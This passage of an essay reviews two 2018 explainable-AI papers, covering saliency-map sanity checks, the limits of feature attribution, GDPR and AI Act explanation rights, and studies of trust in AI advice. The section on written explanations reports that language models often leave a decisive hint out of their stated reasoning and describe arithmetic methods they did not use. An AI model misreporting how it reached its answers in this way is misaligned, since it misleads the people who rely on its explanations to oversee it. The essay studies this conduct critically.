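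Goebel's group became more critical of heat maps. In 2020, Atakishiyev and colleagues called them superficial "hints" that are useful for debugging but do little to help a lay person understand a mistake.

The same paper grades explanation systems on a scale from 0 to 4. A system at level 0 gives no explanation, and one at level 1 gives a single type of explanation. Level 2 adds an alternative type, such as a sentence beside a heat map. At level 3, the system also considers what the explainee (the person receiving the explanation) already knows. At level 4, that person can ask follow-up questions.

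The group places heat maps at level 1. By its criteria, the bird sentences also belong there, though it places the follow-up with the critic at level 2. The system of Park and colleagues reaches level 2 because it explains both in writing and by pointing. Deep Tensor is at level 1, or at level 2 if its list of influential factors and its path count as separate explanations. Atakishiyev and colleagues knew of no system at level 3 or 4. In the 1970s, physicians using MYCIN could ask WHY repeatedly, so it had some of the interaction that level 4 requires, but it did not model what they knew.

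The scale doesn't measure faithfulness, so a system could reach level 4 by discussing its decisions fluently and in terms suited to each person, while misreporting how it made them.

### Later tests of heat maps

Two months after the Hamburg conference, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a simple test of whether a heat map depends on what a network has learned. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps made before and after. If they look alike, the map cannot explain the network's learned behaviour.

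Some methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, do badly. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), that method's maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation, and reported a rank correlation close to zero once the last layer was random. Babiker and Goebel's printed formula would fail for the final layers, because its feature maps come from an earlier layer and randomising the later ones would leave the normalised picture unchanged.

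Passing the test proves less than failing it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data, and that two rival methods both pass a modified version. It also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation for a classifier designed to be interpretable, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This inference goes too far, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

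Methods that give each input feature a score also have a mathematical limit, which Blair Bilodeau and colleagues studied in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Many popular ones are "complete", meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline input. Suppose a model has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. If the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, the feature's score is 1, whether the output rises steadily between them or climbs to 2 and is still falling at the input. A small increase in the feature would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, but the score is the same in both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently rich classes of models, methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at such questions. Running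 the model again with a changed input often works better.

Despite these results, post-hoc methods still predominate in medical imaging, according to Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), who reviewed about 409 studies in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*. They add that when a network produces an explanation along with its prediction, researchers still have to validate the explanation afterwards.

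### Written explanations and internal computations

Language models now write far more fluent explanations than the sentences about birds, but these explanations can still justify an answer without faithfully describing how the model reached it. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

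Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank found that in models that handle both pictures and text, the picture contributes more when the model writes its explanation than when it chooses its answer. There was a similar mismatch in the activity pictures, where the image also affected the explanation and the answer differently.

Researchers have made more progress by examining the network itself, as in the studies of chess concepts in AlphaZero. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced intermediate steps inside a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its internal activity with a large set of features, many of which a person can interpret, and mapped how the features influence one another on a given prompt. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became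 active before it produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a heat map because it shows that the intermediate step helped produce the answer.

Researchers can therefore now sometimes gain the kind of insight that Goebel and colleagues thought was often impossible, and they did not need a handwritten model of the domain to do so. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation.

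Their work also shows how much a written explanation can differ from the computation behind it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, its explanation was the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

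## The companion overview, and how both papers were received

"Explainable AI: the new 42?" argues for explanations so that people can examine a program's conclusions. The companion overview, *Current Advances, Trends and Challenges of Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* (Holzinger, Kieseberg and colleagues, 2018), adds the protection of personal data as another reason. It announces a new "AI spring" after the "AI winter" that followed the field's early disappointments. The overview is an eight-page editorial without experiments, and its four authors also edited the conference volume.

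The editors cite industry, public money and conferences as evidence of the AI spring. Companies "from Amazon to Zalando" were working on AI, and start-ups were multiplying. The European Union was aiming for 20 billion euros of public and private investment. Researchers were calling for a European laboratory, ELLIS, because most of the leading laboratories were in North America. The main machine learning conference had started as a small meeting in Denver in 1987 and was attracting more and more people. The optimism turned out to be justified, but these signs measure money and attention, and hopes for AI had also been extremely high before the winter.

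The editors call the black box the "greatest problem" because people lose trust in decisions that even experts cannot follow. In their hospital example, patients have to trust that their data are safe from theft and that analysts will use only what the patients agreed to. Medical experts who feed their knowledge into a system have to trust that nobody will manipulate it later. These concerns are real but mostly about how people store and handle data. A hospital could address them with access controls and audit logs while still using a black box, and explaining a diagnosis would not reassure patients about data theft.

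### From privacy to explainability

A hospital that shares data with research partners can lose control of where the data go next. One response is to fingerprint the data, which means making small changes to each partner's copy so that a leaked copy reveals who leaked it. The editors set four requirements for this:

- The owner can trace a leak from a single complete record.
- Partners who compare their copies cannot remove the marks or frame somebody else.
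- The method needs little computing time and storage.
- The marks distort the data as little as possible.

Tracing a leak from any single record conflicts with keeping the distortion low, because every record then has to carry a mark.

The requirements are sensible but have little to do with explainable AI, since the marks are in the data and not in a model. The editors nevertheless conclude that nobody can soundly design such mechanisms without more insight into the internal workings of the systems they protect. They give no argument for this, and their own reference list includes evidence against it, a collusion-resistant fingerprinting algorithm that Kieseberg, Weippl and others published in 2014.

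They have a better case with anonymised data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, required researchers to get consent for rather narrow uses of personal data. Laboratories therefore preferred to anonymise their records, which removes the need for consent. But anonymising makes the data less precise, and a model may learn something different as a result.

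Suppose a hospital has eight patients aged 41, 43, 46, 48, 52, 54, 56 and 58, and only the two oldest had complications after an operation. A program that looks for the best age cutoff will put it between 54 and 56 and classify all eight correctly. The hospital then replaces each age with a ten-year band, so that every record matches three others. The band from 50 to 59 contains two patients with complications and two without, so any single prediction for that band will be wrong for two patients.

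The editors want researchers to measure such distortion, so that a laboratory can choose an anonymisation method that suits its learning algorithm. They cite earlier work showing that the distortion can be large, then assert without support that understanding a model's decisions "would definitely help" in estimating it. In the example, comparing eight correct answers with six is enough to estimate the distortion without an explanation. An explanation could help reduce it, though. If the hospital knew that the original model used an age limit of about 55, it could divide the patients into those under 55 and those 55 or over, and the program would again classify everyone correctly. But each of the two oldest patients would then look like only one other person, which protects them less.

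Explanations can also harm privacy, which the overview doesn't mention. Two of its authors, Holzinger and Kieseberg, raised this risk two years later with Longo, Goebel and others in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They warned that somebody might use a model's explanations to infer information about individuals, for instance by running the model on slightly different data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that some explanations do reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

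The editors' remedy for the black boxes themselves is to join ontologies with probabilistic learning. They imagine "stochastic ontologies" that adapt to their context and might work like the human brain, but they do not describe one. In a very simple version, a learned model might estimate that a patient has a 70 percent chance of a liver abscess but only a 50 percent chance of an infection. The system could use an ontology containing the fact that every liver abscess is an infection to raise the second estimate to at least 70 percent and give the reason. The ontology would not explain how the model arrived at its 70 percent estimate.

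### The right to an explanation

The overview refers to a "right of explanation" under the GDPR as if the law clearly contained one, although lawyers were still arguing about this. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman had popularised the idea in a paper that first circulated in 2016. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that the law mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they took to mean a general description of how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles responded that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, and that this amounts to a right to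 explanation, whatever it is called. The overview also gives the law's starting date as 28 May 2018, when it was 25 May.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as too poor. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how.

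Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The judges suggest that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she would have passed with an income 200 euros a month higher. It can work this out by rerunning the model with changed inputs, without building the explicit model of learned knowledge that Goebel and colleagues wanted. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's.

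The words "actually applied" matter for the methods in the 42 paper. A sentence that merely fits the decision, like the bird descriptions that cite features the classifier may not have used, would probably not be enough. The judgment in effect requires some faithfulness, although the court does not use that term or say how to test for it.

So the overview was premature rather than wrong, at least for decisions that a machine makes alone. But many of the decisions it was concerned with are made by a physician or an official with a program's help. Article 86 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers some of these. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when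 an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right, set out in Article 86, formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the timetable as the European Union amended it in 2026, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so people will probably have to wait until then to use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the uses in Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

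Diagnosis is mostly absent from that list. A program that looks for prostate cancer would normally be a medical device, which the AI Act covers under a different annex. A patient whose physician relied on such a program could therefore probably not invoke Article 86, even though both papers treat medicine as the field where explanations matter most. In the fields the article does cover, the consumer organisation BEUC wants more than it offers. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for guidelines under which organisations would explain high-risk decisions without waiting for a request.

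### More trust and better-placed trust

Both papers present explanations as a way to increase trust, and "Explainable AI: the new 42?" calls trust "mandatory in safety-critical systems". Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust.

Greater trust in a program is useful only when its answers are correct. Suppose a program advises a physician on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. Without explanations, she accepts 64 of the 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. She is right 76 times, 64 times by agreeing with the program and 12 times by overruling it. With explanations, she accepts 90 percent of both kinds, or 72 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. She now accepts 90 answers instead of 72, which would count as a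 success in a study of trust. But she accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and she is right only 74 times.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar result in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In the earlier test by Park and colleagues, explanations did help people spot a system's errors, but those participants could see the correct answer.

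The largest review of joint decisions is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, who analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, but not when it was the AI, where it did worse. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

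This is a problem for the idea of AI as a co-pilot. A hospital that compared its physicians before and after they got the program would see a benefit, but it would not notice that the program alone might have done better or that the explanations were adding little. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of explanation, so a better kind might still help. But neither 2018 paper gives a reason to expect that trust will rise only when it is warranted.

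### What other researchers cite the papers for

Crossref, which registers scholarly publications and counts citations between them, listed 204 citations of the 42 paper and 132 of the overview in June 2026. Those are good numbers for a workshop introduction and an editorial, but they include self-citations and do not show whether anyone used the papers' arguments.

An early example is Schoenborn and Althoff (2019), in *Recent Trends in XAI*, a survey from Germany. They cite both papers for one claim, that machine learning relies mainly on black boxes, which endangers users' trust, especially in medicine. They draw more on the overview, taking from it signs of growing interest in AI and the view that trust, privacy and security are the core problems. They update one of these signs, reporting that tickets for the main machine learning conference had since sold out within 11 minutes. They do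 not discuss the call for explicit models, but they describe the kind of work they do themselves, in which a program justifies a diagnosis by showing similar past cases.

Schoenborn and Althoff also complain that most of the recent methods they surveyed lack studies with users. The same is true of much of what the 42 paper presents, but they criticise neither paper. Goebel and his co-authors make similarly light use of their own work in their 2020 article with Longo, where they cite the 42 paper to support the remark that researchers have applied explainable AI in many fields. The article's reference list misspells Goebel's name.

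Cynthia Rudin raised a more serious objection, directed at the whole field rather than at these authors. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that an explanation produced by a second model cannot be completely faithful to the first, because if it were, nobody would need the first. For decisions about health or prison, she wanted models simple enough to understand directly. Her argument counts against most of the methods in "Explainable AI: the new 42?", but it is similar to the case made there for explicit models.

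### Where the authors went next

The explainable AI workshop returned at the 2019 conference. Luca Longo then joined Goebel, Lécué, Kieseberg and Holzinger to write the opening article of the 2020 volume, in effect a sequel to both papers. Longo and colleagues still hope to join learning with symbolic reasoning, and they still regard gaining users' trust as one of the main reasons for an explanation. They also describe a well-known trade-off in which more explainable models are usually less accurate. Rudin denies that this trade-off holds generally, particularly for data whose features already mean something to people.

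The sequel is more careful about the law than the overview is. According to the sequel, explanations could reveal where, when and to what extent an analysis used one person's data, but giving this much detail was "currently not a binding requirement". The 2025 judgment has since made part of this disclosure binding for automated decisions.

Longo and colleagues' main advance is on how to judge an explanation, which the 42 paper left vague. Their example is an IKEA assembly diagram. The diagram works if people can build the furniture with it, and an experimenter can also record how long they take and which arrows they misread. Longo and colleagues combine this with "causability", a term from Holzinger's 2019 work for how well an explanation gives a human expert a causal understanding in a particular setting. They want researchers to measure causability by effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction,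 as designers measure the usability of software. This improves on asking whether people trust the system, but an expert could still be satisfied with an inaccurate explanation of the model.

By 2023 the overview's four authors had moved further from trust as the goal. With Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner, they published *Controllable AI*, whose subtitle presents control as a possible alternative to trustworthiness in complex systems. In 2018 they had treated the black box as the first problem to solve, but they now looked for ways to manage systems that remained opaque. They doubted that anyone could make deep learning systems fully trustworthy while the models lack explainability, so they proposed that engineers find ways to detect when they are losing control of a system and to manage the loss. Transparent decisions remained one of several techniques they listed.

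Holzinger continued to work on explanation. He, Lécué and Stumpf wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) with 16 others, a manifesto that sets out 27 open problems in nine groups. In 2025 he published *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* with Kurt Zatloukal and Heimo Müller. The question bears on much of his earlier work, because his research on human-in-the-loop learning had assumed that a person could usefully step in.

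Goebel's later work stayed closer to the subject of the 2018 paper. In 2025 he gave talks on debugging foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. "Explainable AI: the new 42?" had already criticized the "un-debuggability" of neural networks, with the wrongly captioned dog as its example.
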